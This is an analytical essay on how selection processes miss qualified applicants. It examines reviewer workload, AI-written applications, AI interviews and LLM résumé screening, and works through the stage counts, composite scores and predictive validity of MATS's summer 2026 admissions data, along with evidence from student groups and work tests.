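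The Norwegian funders gave some reviewers more responsibility for examining an application in depth. These reviewers disagreed in their scores roughly 6% less than ordinary panel members did, while outside specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues suggested that time and effort reduce disagreement more dependably than expertise does. However, they had no data on how long anyone spent, and the funders hadn't assigned the roles at random.

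Hesselberg and colleagues cite several studies in which people who reviewed many applications were stricter and more reliable than those who reviewed few, which is evidence against the idea that a heavy load makes reviewers careless. Practice may help, because someone who has read a hundred applications has a better sense of what a typical one looks like. Or funders may send more work to their best reviewers. Either way, a program that needs 2,000 readings might do better with 20 people reading 100 applications each than with 200 people reading ten.

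More time also helps only if reviewers use it to learn something relevant. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, interviewing students made predictions of their grades less accurate.

None of these studies randomly gave some reviewers more files or less time and then checked whose choices turned out better. Hesselberg and colleagues list workload among the data that future research needs. AIBS's *Study The Process*, a bibliography of research on grant review, has a section on assignment load, which includes a 2005 paper on how to divide proposals among reviewers to get a good ranking. That paper addresses a related problem, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes when a reader has five minutes for a file instead of ten. The claim that overloaded readers make more mistakes is therefore the least supported part of the argument that growth makes selection worse.

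Programs commonly cope with growth by rejecting everyone below a certain score before anyone reads the applications closely. This cutoff throws information away if the program then treats everyone who passed as equal. Mutz and colleagues cite calculations by MacCallum and colleagues (2002) showing that turning a scale into pass or fail reduces a reliability of 0.80 to 0.60, and one of 0.60 to 0.40. In the second case, the highest possible validity drops from 0.77 to 0.63. Adding the scores to later assessments avoids some of this loss, but it doesn't help the people already rejected.

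In return, the cutoff gives readers more time for the remaining applicants. That extra time could justify losing a few good people at the first stage if rushed reading is much less accurate, but if it is only slightly less accurate, the program may be rejecting them for little benefit.

A fellowship could measure how much agreement falls when people read faster by giving a random tenth of its applications to a second group of readers, some of whom have half the usual time. The repeat reviews at NeurIPS in 2021 added about 10% to the committees' workload. To learn about accuracy, the fellowship would also have to admit some of the applicants on whom the two groups disagreed and see how they did.

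## Applications written with AI

Readers used to learn about an applicant from both the content of a written answer and the effort the applicant had put into writing it well. AI writing tools have made good writing weaker evidence of effort, and they have also made it easier to apply.

### Why a tailored letter is informative

Economists call an action a *signal* if it takes effort or money and reveals something an employer can't see directly. Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973. A signal is informative if it takes less effort or money for good candidates than for weak ones. A tailored letter often meets that condition, because applicants who know a mentor's research can write about it quickly, and those who badly want the place mind the work less.

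Suppose an able applicant needs one hour to write a good letter about a mentor's research, and a weaker applicant needs five. Each is willing to spend at most three hours for the advantage it would give them.

1. The able applicant writes the letter. The weaker one sends a generic letter, because five hours is too long.
2. The mentor notices the pattern and favors people who send tailored letters.
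3. An AI tool becomes available that writes a tailored letter for anyone in five minutes.
4. Both applicants now send one, so the mentor can't tell them apart this way and stops giving letters much weight.
5. Each application takes minutes instead of an hour, so both people apply to more programs.

Mentors now have more applications and learn less from each. The facts in a letter, such as the applicant's past projects, are still useful, but mentors can no longer infer much from how much effort it seems to have taken.

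The loss of validity can outweigh the benefit of a larger pool. In the ranking model, if a program went from admitting 10% of applicants to 5% while its validity fell from 0.50 to 0.40 because letters had become uninformative, the fellows' average quality would drop from 0.88 to 0.83 standard deviations above the pool's average.

### Before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people compete for short jobs. Each applicant names a price and writes a proposal, usually in less than two minutes. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which received 2.7 million applications. During that period, ChatGPT came out (November 2022) and the website added its own AI proposal writer (April 2023).

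A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the applicant had read the job post and understood the task. Proposals copied almost word for word from the applicant's earlier ones got no credit for tailoring.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Applications the employer probably looked at, per job | about 12 | about 17 |
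| Applications from people who had never had a job on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Increase in a hired worker's chance of finishing with a five-star rating, per extra point of proposal score | 1.7 percentage points | none |

The later figures in the last three rows are for jobs posted after March 2024. Before ChatGPT, people who spent longer on a proposal tended to write a better one and were also more likely to do the job well. Among proposals written with the website's AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores. Employers gave proposals less weight, so they seem to have noticed that proposals had become less informative.

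Applications per job more than doubled, but the number that employers looked at rose by only about 40%. Employers were therefore more likely to overlook a good applicant even before they tried to judge the proposals.

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then simulated it without informative proposals to estimate how losing that signal changes who gets the work. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The real change up to 2024 was probably smaller, because employers still gave proposals some weight.

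A fellowship might also lose less than this, because it has tests, references and interviews. On Freelancer.com, the other things employers could see, such as a worker's reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Part of the simulated effect also came from price, because able workers tended to charge more and lost jobs to cheaper competitors. Lower wages left the employers in the simulation no worse off overall, but a fellowship with a fixed stipend wouldn't save money this way.

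Even an effect as large as the simulated one would barely change the miss rate. If a fellowship that admitted 10% of its qualified applicants began admitting 19% fewer of them, its miss rate would rise from 90% to about 92%. But the fellowship would lose almost a fifth of its qualified fellows, and all the additional misses would be error misses.

Employers on Freelancer.com were not clearly worse off after ChatGPT's release, as workers completed jobs at 99% of the earlier rate. AI may have helped weaker programmers both write proposals and do the work, which would hide the effect of poorer hiring decisions.

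Ordinary employers also report rising numbers of applications. The software company Workday found a median of 69 applicants per filled job, up from 58 a year earlier, though jobs still took about 60 days to fill (Past the Bots, *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)*, 2026). LinkedIn's CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, 2026). In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 48% of UK employers had encountered problems with AI-generated application materials, and 28% mentioned more applications from unqualified people. In New Zealand, many job seekers get no feedback because employers can't keep up (Edmunds, *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*, 2026).

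Most of these figures come from companies that sell hiring services or software. A shortage of jobs would also raise the number of applicants per opening, so AI probably caused only part of the increase.

### Help with writing can also reveal ability

An experiment from before ChatGPT seems to contradict the idea that writing tools make hiring worse. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) covers 480,948 people who signed up to an online job market in the summer of 2021. A random half got a tool that corrected spelling and grammar and suggested clearer wording for their profiles. Among the roughly 195,000 who completed a profile and got approval, the tool raised the share who found work within a month from 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 8%.

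Employers gave assisted workers an average private rating of 8.84 out of 10, compared with 8.835 for the others. If good writing had been a signal of ability, the tool should have led employers to hire weaker people and rate them lower. The researchers concluded instead that clear writing makes it easier for employers to see what someone can do.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because only about one in 13 of the assisted workers who found a job did so because of the tool. If those workers had been rated a full point lower than the rest, the group's average would have fallen by less than 0.1 points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers thought they could have detected a much smaller difference, but that seems optimistic.

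The two studies can both be right because they looked at different kinds of help. The 2021 tool corrected what people had already written about themselves, while ChatGPT can read a job post and write the whole proposal. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers valued proposals tailored to the job, but found no clear sign that employers valued more general qualities such as correct English. A grammar checker could therefore make profiles clearer without removing the signal that employers cared about.

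The experiment also helped only some of the people competing for work, and those it helped did not send more applications. When everyone has the same tool, it gives no one an advantage, and employers have time to change how they read applications.

AI help with English in fellowship applications could prevent false negatives among people who have good research ideas but write English poorly. However, AI that supplies the ideas could cause false negatives by making weaker applicants look as good as stronger ones. Reviewers would have difficulty telling which kind of help an applicant had.

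Readers are not good at recognizing AI writing. In *Re-evaluating the role of personal statements in pediatric residency admissions*, Curry, Kirpalani and colleagues (2025) took 30 real statements by applicants to a Canadian training program for doctors and had ChatGPT write 30 more using the same applicants' details. Four faculty members correctly guessed 59% of the time whether a person or ChatGPT had written a statement, and they scored the two kinds about equally. They also agreed with one another no better than chance. The study was small, but it suggests that some personal statements were poor evidence even when people wrote them without help. If so, AI could not have made those statements much less informative.

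### AI-written text in MATS applications

MATS used the AI detector Pangram on its summer 2026 applications. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 applicants it could check, or 37%. It flagged about half of the answers to Technical Governance track questions and a third or more of those to Empirical track questions, but only 7% to 12% of writing samples.

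On the question with the most answers, mentors later ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answers the software had flagged and 9.7% of those whose answers it considered human. Selectors may have disliked the style, or the answers may have been worse for other reasons. People who rely on AI to write an application may also be less experienced or less interested in the program. MATS says its analysis can't distinguish between a penalty for AI text and lower quality, so the difference doesn't show that using AI hurt anyone's chances.

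The flag was also a weak predictor of whom mentors would rank. The highest AI score on any of an applicant's answers had an AUC of 0.57 overall and 0.55 among Empirical applicants who had reached the mentors.

Automatically rejecting everyone with a flagged answer would have created false negatives. The percentages imply that mentors ranked about 22 of the 430 people flagged on the most widely answered question, and about 150 of the 1,546 others. Rejecting those 430 would have reduced the pool by 22%, but also removed about 13% of the applicants mentors ranked.

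MATS suggested that "the current implicit penalty seems to work" and considered making the policy more explicit. But as with the coding test, its applicant data show only whom mentors chose, not who would do good research.

Some of the people flagged probably wrote their own answers. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (2026) reports how another detector, GPTZero, rated essays sent to an American medical school. GPTZero flagged 12.3% of the main essays from 2023–24 as more likely than not to involve AI, but also 2.7% of those from 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed. If its false positive rate was the same in both years, about a fifth of the essays it flagged in 2023–24 were written by people.

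The detector also rated essays by visa holders as less likely to be human than those by US citizens. Visa holders may have used AI more often, or the software may have mistaken second-language writing for AI writing. The researchers advised schools not to use detectors on individual applications. MATS likewise warns that its software can flag people who used AI only to edit their English. That editing might otherwise have saved some of them from a mistaken rejection.

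Employers make this kind of mistake too. Cawley (2026) reports in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* that 90% of recruiters in one study admitted to turning away real candidates they had taken for AI. This figure doesn't show how many candidates they rejected this way.

### Interviews by AI

If written answers have become less informative, a program could get new evidence by interviewing more applicants. Mentors don't have time to interview thousands of people, but an AI system could.

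*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the largest test, an experiment with 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed a first screen had an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, or could choose between them. Human recruiters made all the decisions, using the interview and a standardized test.

In Jabarian and Henkel's study, applicants interviewed by AI got an offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a person. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The 2026 version of the paper reported that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that only some of the hires had performance records.

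The result is useful evidence about false negatives because recruiters judged each applicant against a standard instead of filling a fixed number of places. If the additional offers went to people who met the standard, human interviews had been missing at least a tenth of those who did, and these would all be error misses. The AI covered more of the required topics on average, which may have given recruiters more information. Recruiters may also have judged interviews more generously when they hadn't conducted them, but the higher number of people who stayed suggests that many of the extra offers were sound.

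Staying for a month in a customer service job is a much lower standard than doing good research. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the company after the study. AI interviews may not save readers' time, since recruiters took about twice as long to review them, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

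*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied junior technical jobs, which are closer to a fellowship. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw each applicant's résumé and a report on the interview, while others saw the résumé and an automatic résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. Of the applicants chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one job, found a similar difference, but it could have been due to chance.

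The reports improved predictions most where résumés were least informative. In past data from the same company, they raised the AUC for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others. That is promising for fellowships that don't require a doctorate or publications. But the experiments measured success in another interview rather than at work, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI interviewer.

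About 75% of the people invited to these 30-to-40-minute interviews never completed them. A program wouldn't count these people as rejected, so they wouldn't appear in its miss rate, but it would still lose any good applicants among them.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) measured how many of 3,296 applicants for technology jobs continued to the next step. Of those who only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those asked to do a live online interview and 40% of those asked to record answers to set questions. People with a college degree dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else. It made little difference whether applicants expected an AI or a person to assess the recording, so the recorded format seems to have been the main problem.

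An interview takes more effort than an AI-written letter, so completing one could act as a new signal. The evidence for this is mixed. In the study by Aka and colleagues, people who skipped the interview were less likely to have a new job five months later, which suggests that they were looking less hard. But the results of Avery and colleagues suggest that recorded interviews put off well-qualified people as much as anyone. Requiring an interview may therefore remove casual applicants without improving the average ability of those who remain.

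Among people who completed interviews, AI scores predicted employment and seniority a year later at least twice as well as professional recruiters' scores did. But getting a job depends partly on other employers' judgment, and many large companies use the same interview platform, so the AI's scores could reflect both what employers look for and how good people are at the work.

### Résumé screening by AI

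Less evidence supports AI screening of written applications, although programs such as MATS already use it to decide which applicants people will consider. In Cowgill's field experiment, a model trained to select résumés found good candidates whom human screeners had passed over, but a general-purpose language model might not do the same. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) notes that most research on these models tests whether they treat demographic groups equally, not whether they pick the better candidate. The few studies of accuracy mostly compare the models with human ratings or past hiring decisions, which may be wrong.

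Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote several versions of the same fictional résumés, changing the wording and layout but not the evidence of competence. The six setups they tested, all using openly available language models, gave inconsistent decisions across the versions, and models that were better at identifying strong candidates were not necessarily more consistent. An applicant could therefore fail a screen because of how they presented their experience, while an equally qualified applicant with a better writing tool could pass.

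Screening models trained on a program's past decisions can also reject too many applicants. If a program invites 5% of its applicants to interview, a model that rejects everyone will agree with 95% of its decisions. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Guide to Navigating AI Use Cases in Medical Education Selection* (2025) warns that such models may miss qualified candidates for this reason. It recommends penalizing a model more for missing someone the program invited than for selecting someone it didn't. This makes the model less likely to reject the kind of applicant the program used to invite, but it doesn't help the kind that human selectors have always overlooked, because the training data record those rejections as correct.

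## What alignment fellowships found in their own records

An unsigned analysis of MATS's records, dated May 10, 2026, shows how many applicants for the summer 2026 cohort remained after each selection stage. Its notes refer to an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so AI probably did much of the work. The written summaries sometimes disagree with the tables. For example, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says the share of applicants with doctorates has "shrunk modestly", but its table shows that share falling from 28% to 8% in a single round. The tables are more reliable because they come more directly from the data.

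MATS's *Summer 2026* confirms that admissions for the 120 places have several stages. In its advice to applicants, MATS says it selects about 4–7% of them, which is consistent with the 5.7% in the analysis. Neither page gives counts for each stage.

### Where the rejections happened

The table uses the counts in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
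|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the AI screen | 1,991 | 212 |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 1,187 |
| Got a work test, interview or other follow-up | 519 | 285 |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 330 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 63 |

The 63 people on the last line are the plausible capacity misses, because a mentor wanted them but MATS waitlisted them. If "qualified" means a mentor ranked the applicant, the miss rate was 33%. That is a minimum, since it leaves out any good applicants whom mentors never saw or wrongly passed over. Some of the 63 may have got in later, because MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that only 108 people accepted an offer.

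Strong applicants who were rejected because they were misjudged are more likely to be among the other 2,014 people. More than half of those 2,014 were eliminated at the second stage, where an AI-graded score decided most cases.

### The composite score

About three quarters of the applicants chose the Empirical track. For these 1,683 people, a language model graded several skills, and MATS combined the grades into one number between 0 and 4:

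composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution grade was a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and math (20%). MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted.

Suppose two applicants get a 3 for everything. The one with directly relevant experience has a composite of 3.0, while the one who did equally good research in a distant field has 2.4, slightly below the 2.46 average for Empirical applicants who reached mentors. MATS says it wants talented people whom traditional pipelines may overlook, and that many successful fellows come from fields such as math and physics. The multiplier makes it harder for those people to reach mentors.

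MATS chose its composite weights by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculates the weights that would have best predicted which of 480 applicants the mentors ranked.

| Skill | Weight MATS used | Weight that best fits mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Machine learning engineering | 0.175 | 0.00 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Math | 0.07 | 0.23 |
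| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The new weights look quite different, but they raise the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71. That gain is probably overstated, because the analysis tested the weights on the same people it had used to choose them. Giving all five skills equal weight does as well as MATS's own weights.

A bigger problem may be that mentors in different streams want different skills. MATS found that mentors in interpretability, who study the inner workings of AI models, favored math and research skills, while those working on controlling and overseeing AI systems favored software engineering and soft skills. A single cutoff can therefore remove a specialist whom mentors in one stream would have wanted.

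### How well it predicted mentors' choices

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that, across all Empirical applicants, the composite had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether a mentor would rank someone. This figure is partly circular because MATS used the composite to decide which applicants mentors would see, and mentors could rank only those applicants.

A score can have a high AUC even if it is unrelated to mentors' choices, as long as it determines which applicants the mentors see. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the 400 with the highest scores go to mentors, and the mentors pick 100 of those at random. The score's AUC across all 1,000 applicants would be 0.83.

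MATS's cutoff was less strict than that, because some people with low composite scores reached mentors by other routes. The table divides the Empirical applicants into fifths by composite score, with counts calculated from the percentages in the analysis.

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached mentors | Mentors ranked | Share ranked of those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
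| Second | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Third | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

If mentors had chosen at random from the applicants who reached them, the composite would still have had an AUC of about 0.68 in the whole pool. More than half of its apparent advantage over guessing therefore comes from the cutoff.

The fairer test, which covers only people who reached mentors, also gave an AUC of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72). The composite was useful, since mentors ranked people in the highest fifth of composite scores about five times as often as those in the lowest. But many applicants with high scores went unranked, and some with low scores were ranked.

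The table also allows a rough estimate of how many people the cutoff missed. The cutoff excluded 892 Empirical applicants. If mentors had ranked them at the same rate as people in the same fifth who got through, they would have ranked about 79 more people than the 147 they did. The cutoff's miss rate, by the mentors' standard, would then be 35%. The real figure is probably lower, because low scorers who reached mentors often had something else in their favor and each stream ranks only a few people.

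Even the fairer AUC may be too high. It includes 791 people who applied to a stream, but the stage-by-stage counts show only 638 Empirical applicants reaching mentors. If MATS rejected the other 153 before a mentor read their applications, this AUC is partly circular too. Another part of MATS's analysis, *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, covers a narrower group of 575 people, and the AUC calculated from its table is about 0.62.

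That page recommends a stricter cutoff, at around the 30th to 40th percentile of people who reach mentors, and says this would not exclude anyone with a real chance. Its table doesn't support that. Mentors ranked 33 of the 235 people below the 40th percentile, a quarter of everyone ranked in the table. They ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of the people in the four lowest tenths, so there was no clear cutoff below which applicants had no chance. Some of those low scorers may have reached mentors by special routes, but a strict cutoff would have removed them as well.

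### People who failed the cutoff but got through

MATS let some people past the cutoff for other reasons, and their results are the nearest thing it has to a direct measurement of its misses. The table gives the figures from MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*

| Group | People | Mentors ranked | 95% confidence interval | Average composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Empirical applicants who reached mentors | 791 | 147 (19%) | 16–21% | 2.46 |
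| Advanced for top coding scores | 14 | 5 (36%) | 16–61% | 2.55 |
| One mentor's trainees who failed the cutoff | 14 | 8 (57%) | 33–79% | 2.12 |
| The same mentor's trainees who passed | 9 | 5 (56%) | 27–81% | 2.87 |
| Advanced because the AI recommended them to other streams | 118 | 13 (11%) | 7–18% | 2.25 |

If these groups don't overlap, 26 of the 147 Empirical applicants whom mentors ranked (about 18%) had failed the cutoff, and MATS would have lost them without the special routes. Selecting on the composite alone would therefore have produced false negatives, at least by the mentors' standard.

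The first group of 14 had scored in the top 10% on the coding test. Mentors ranked 5 of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way, so MATS concluded that letting the strong coders through "added clear value". But those lowest scorers had an average composite score of 0.06 out of 4, so their scores were probably missing or wrong. Mentors ranked 19% of all the applicants who reached them, which is a better comparison, and 5 out of 14 is too few to show that the strong coders did better than that.

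It is also unsurprising that mentors liked the five. In earlier cohorts, coding scores had predicted admission but not how mentors later rated the fellows. The five may have been good researchers whom the composite undervalued, or they may just have had the kind of test result that appeals to mentors.

The trainees are a different case because they were already training with a mentor who ran a separate selection process. Most of the eight probably got their ranking through that process. The mentor had much better evidence than an AI grading a written application. But people may overrate those they have trained, and the mentor had already chosen them once.

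MATS's conclusion that the composite had correctly identified the 14 trainees as below the bar is circular, because the composite set the bar. If the mentor was right about them, rejecting them would have been an error miss, which MATS avoided only because the mentor had another way to admit them. Trainees who failed the cutoff were ranked about as often as those who passed, so the composite seems to have been little help in judging this group, though 23 people are too few to be sure.

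None of these rates applies to the hundreds of applicants who had no special route. An applicant without a top coding score or a mentor who knew their work was probably less likely to be ranked than the people in these groups. The 118 applicants the AI recommended are the largest group and perhaps the closest to ordinary applicants, but the AI picked them because they seemed to fit a stream.

MATS could measure its misses by sending mentors a random sample of people below the cutoff without telling them who had failed it. If mentors ranked 8 out of 100, that would suggest about 70 misses among the 892 people below the cutoff, with a plausible range of roughly 35 to 135.

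### What the AI screen's 97.7% means

The AI also recommended whether each stream should consider each applicant. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares 9,143 of these recommendations with the mentors' rankings. Mentors ranked the applicant in 257 cases, and the AI had recommended considering the applicant in 251 of those, or 97.7% (its *recall*).

The AI's recall is less impressive than it sounds, because the AI was in favor in 91% of cases. Approving 91% at random would have given a recall of about 91%. Its recommendations did contain some information, since mentors ranked 5.9% of the applicants it strongly favored, 2.1% of those it leaned toward and 0.7% of those it opposed. But mentors could see the recommendations before they decided, so some of the agreement may come from mentors following the AI.

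The figure also leaves out 212 people whom the first screen rejected and whose applications no mentor ranked. It covers only those who went on to apply to streams, so recall could be 97.7% even if the screen had rejected dozens of excellent applicants.

MATS could check this with little effort by sending mentors 50 of the rejected applications. If the mentors wouldn't rank any of them, the share of rejected applicants worth ranking would probably be below 6%, or at most about 13 out of 212.

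### Predicting how fellows perform

The tests so far compared the scores with mentors' choices. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested whether applications predicted good work. It used data from three earlier cohorts, in which mentors had rated fellows on technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. It used regression to find the combination of application details that best matched these ratings. The result is the share of the *variance* in ratings (how much they differ from fellow to fellow) that this combination explains.

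These shares are too high because of *overfitting*. A regression always fits some chance patterns, and it fits more of them when there are many predictors and few people. Even if all the predictors were random numbers, they would explain an average of k/(n − 1) of the variance, where k is the number of predictors and n the number of people.

The winter 2025 model seems to have used five predictors: the coding score, level of education and three counts of skills at different levels. The later models added four scores from human reviewers. The last two columns are calculated on that basis.

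| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from random predictors | Explained after correcting for overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 57 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The written summary gives the share as less than 25%. Two of the three uncorrected figures are higher than that, but the claim happens to be true after correction. The corrected figures for the last two cohorts correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.34, which are still rough estimates because there were so few fellows.

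Range restriction, by contrast, makes applications look less useful than they are. If the predictions varied twice as much among applicants as among fellows, a correlation of 0.34 among fellows would be about 0.59 among applicants. Calculating the right correction requires knowing how selectors combined the evidence, and their methods differed between streams.

MATS concluded that fine distinctions among the strongest applicants were "largely guesswork" and that it could at best hope to identify people unlikely to succeed. The first conclusion is consistent with the studies of grant reviewers. But MATS can't tell from its data how well it identifies weak applicants, because it didn't admit the people it judged weak.

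Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect standard. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation across the four ratings. This may be because good fellows are good at everything, or because mentors who like a fellow rate them highly on everything (a *halo effect*). If half the variation in ratings came from differences between mentors, even a perfect measure of fellows' ability could explain only half of the variation.

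Other measures of success don't match mentors' ratings. Reviewers also grade a research plan that each fellow writes. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between those grades and mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. The grades had almost no correlation with whether fellows later published. A program could therefore reach different conclusions about whom it had misjudged, depending on the measure it used.

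Application details seemed to predict publication better, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* But one cohort had only 21 fellows in the analysis, and a model with nine predictors could easily reach 0.78 by chance with so few people. The latest fellows also had only about six months to publish.

Kidd had cited rising mentor ratings in the argument about whether MATS fellows were getting better or worse, but MATS found that the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Ratings may have risen before that. They are also weak evidence of whether fellows are improving, because mentors may expect more as fellows improve, and the mentors change.

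### Human reviewers compared with AI

MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* gives a reason for caution about replacing human reviewers with AI. It applied part of the new AI grading to past fellows, counting how many skills each person was familiar with, had used or had mastered. These counts explained 5% of the variance in mentors' ratings in summer 2025 and 6% in winter 2026, about as much as random numbers would explain. Four scores from human reviewers explained 16% and 18%, or about 12% in both cohorts after correcting for overfitting.

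The full composite could predict better because it turns the counts into grades for research, engineering and other skills, but MATS hadn't calculated those grades for the earlier cohorts. On the other hand, selectors had chosen these fellows using the human scores, so range restriction probably reduced the human scores' correlations more than the AI counts'.

When the analysis came out, there were no mentor ratings for the summer 2026 cohort, so nobody had tested the full composite against performance in the program. The closest test was an engineering task that Anthropic and OpenAI set for some of the finalists. The composite had almost no correlation with their results, but MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* notes that range restriction was severe.

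### Two student groups test their scores

Two student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, have tested their application scores. Their fellowships consist of reading and discussion, which is very different from alignment research, but measuring false negatives involves similar difficulties.

The group at Yale interviewed applicants, scored them on several criteria and usually admitted about 15. It later ranked fellows by how involved they had become, from running the group down to dropping out of the fellowship. Interview scores did not predict involvement in any of four rounds.

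| Round | People interviewed | Correlation with later involvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The organizers had already noticed that some people who barely got in became extremely involved. They worried that they had been rejecting similar applicants, so they decided to accept everyone above a basic standard, up to 30 people, and promise any other applicants who met it a place in a later round.

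Commenters objected that the test left out everyone the group had rejected. The organizers replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the spring rounds, so range restriction couldn't fully explain the result. That is reasonable, but the samples were tiny. Even combined, the four rounds are compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.25 among fellows. If interview scores had a correlation of 0.30 with involvement among everyone interviewed, and the group admitted half of them, the correlation among fellows would be only about 0.19, so the interviews could have been somewhat useful without the group being able to tell.

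The organizers' decision was still sensible, because interviews took a lot of time and after four rounds the group had no evidence that they helped. A small program with room for almost everyone can stop relying on its scores without first proving that they are useless.

The group at the London School of Economics (LSE) ran a similar test after rejecting about 60% of its applicants. It interviewed people in groups of four to six, asking them to discuss an article, estimate a number such as how many piano tuners work in London, and debate a difficult choice. Readers also scored applicants' written answers for qualities such as altruism, open-mindedness and commitment.

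LSE's total scores explained about 35% of the variance in overall performance, which combined involvement with the quality of fellows' contributions to discussions. Almost all of the scores' ability to predict discussion quality came from the interviews. An interview score one standard deviation higher went with discussion ratings about 0.74 standard deviations higher. Most of the written criteria did not predict overall performance.

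The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to. LSE's total scores, like Yale's, did not predict involvement, the only outcome Yale looked at. Higher interview scores were linked to more involvement and higher written scores to less, so the two canceled out in the total. LSE mostly succeeded in predicting discussion quality, and its interviews were themselves discussions. Facilitators ran the interviews and later rated the fellows they knew, so some may have rated people they had interviewed and been influenced by their first impression.

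When LSE analyzed each criterion separately, the share of variance explained rose from 35% to 69%, but overfitting probably accounts for much of the increase. With six predictors and 20 fellows, for example, random numbers would explain about 32% of the variance.

Unlike MATS and Yale, LSE also recorded how involved its rejected applicants became. Admitted applicants were more likely to get involved with the group, but the difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for application scores. This suggests that the fellowship itself had little effect on involvement, at least during the one term LSE measured. Yale's organizers, by contrast, suspected that their fellowship increased involvement.

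## Work tests

A work test, like the LSE group's discussion interviews, has applicants do part of what they would do if admitted. They might debug an experiment or criticize a research plan, and someone grades the result.

### What counts as a work test

*A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth et al., 2005) describes a proper work test as one in which applicants perform tasks that closely resemble those of the job. Everyone does them under the same conditions, and experts in the job help design the scoring. Asking applicants what they know or what they would do in some situation doesn't count.

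The 20-minute reasoning test on MATS's application form is a general ability test. Its puzzles look nothing like research, so it is useful only if people who solve them quickly also turn out to be good researchers. A standard coding quiz is closer to the job, because many fellows write code every day, but its problems are generic and specify what the program should do, whereas fellows have to work out which experiment is worth running. In a trial period, the person does the real job for weeks, usually for pay. That gives much better evidence than a few hours' work, but a fellowship can't offer trials to many people because each one takes up a mentor's time, just as a fellowship place does.

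The main argument for work tests goes back to the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell, who in 1968 objected to using tests as "signs" of an underlying trait. They thought past performance was the best predictor of future performance, according to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), so an employer should look for examples of the required behavior in an applicant's history and use a work sample if there aren't any.

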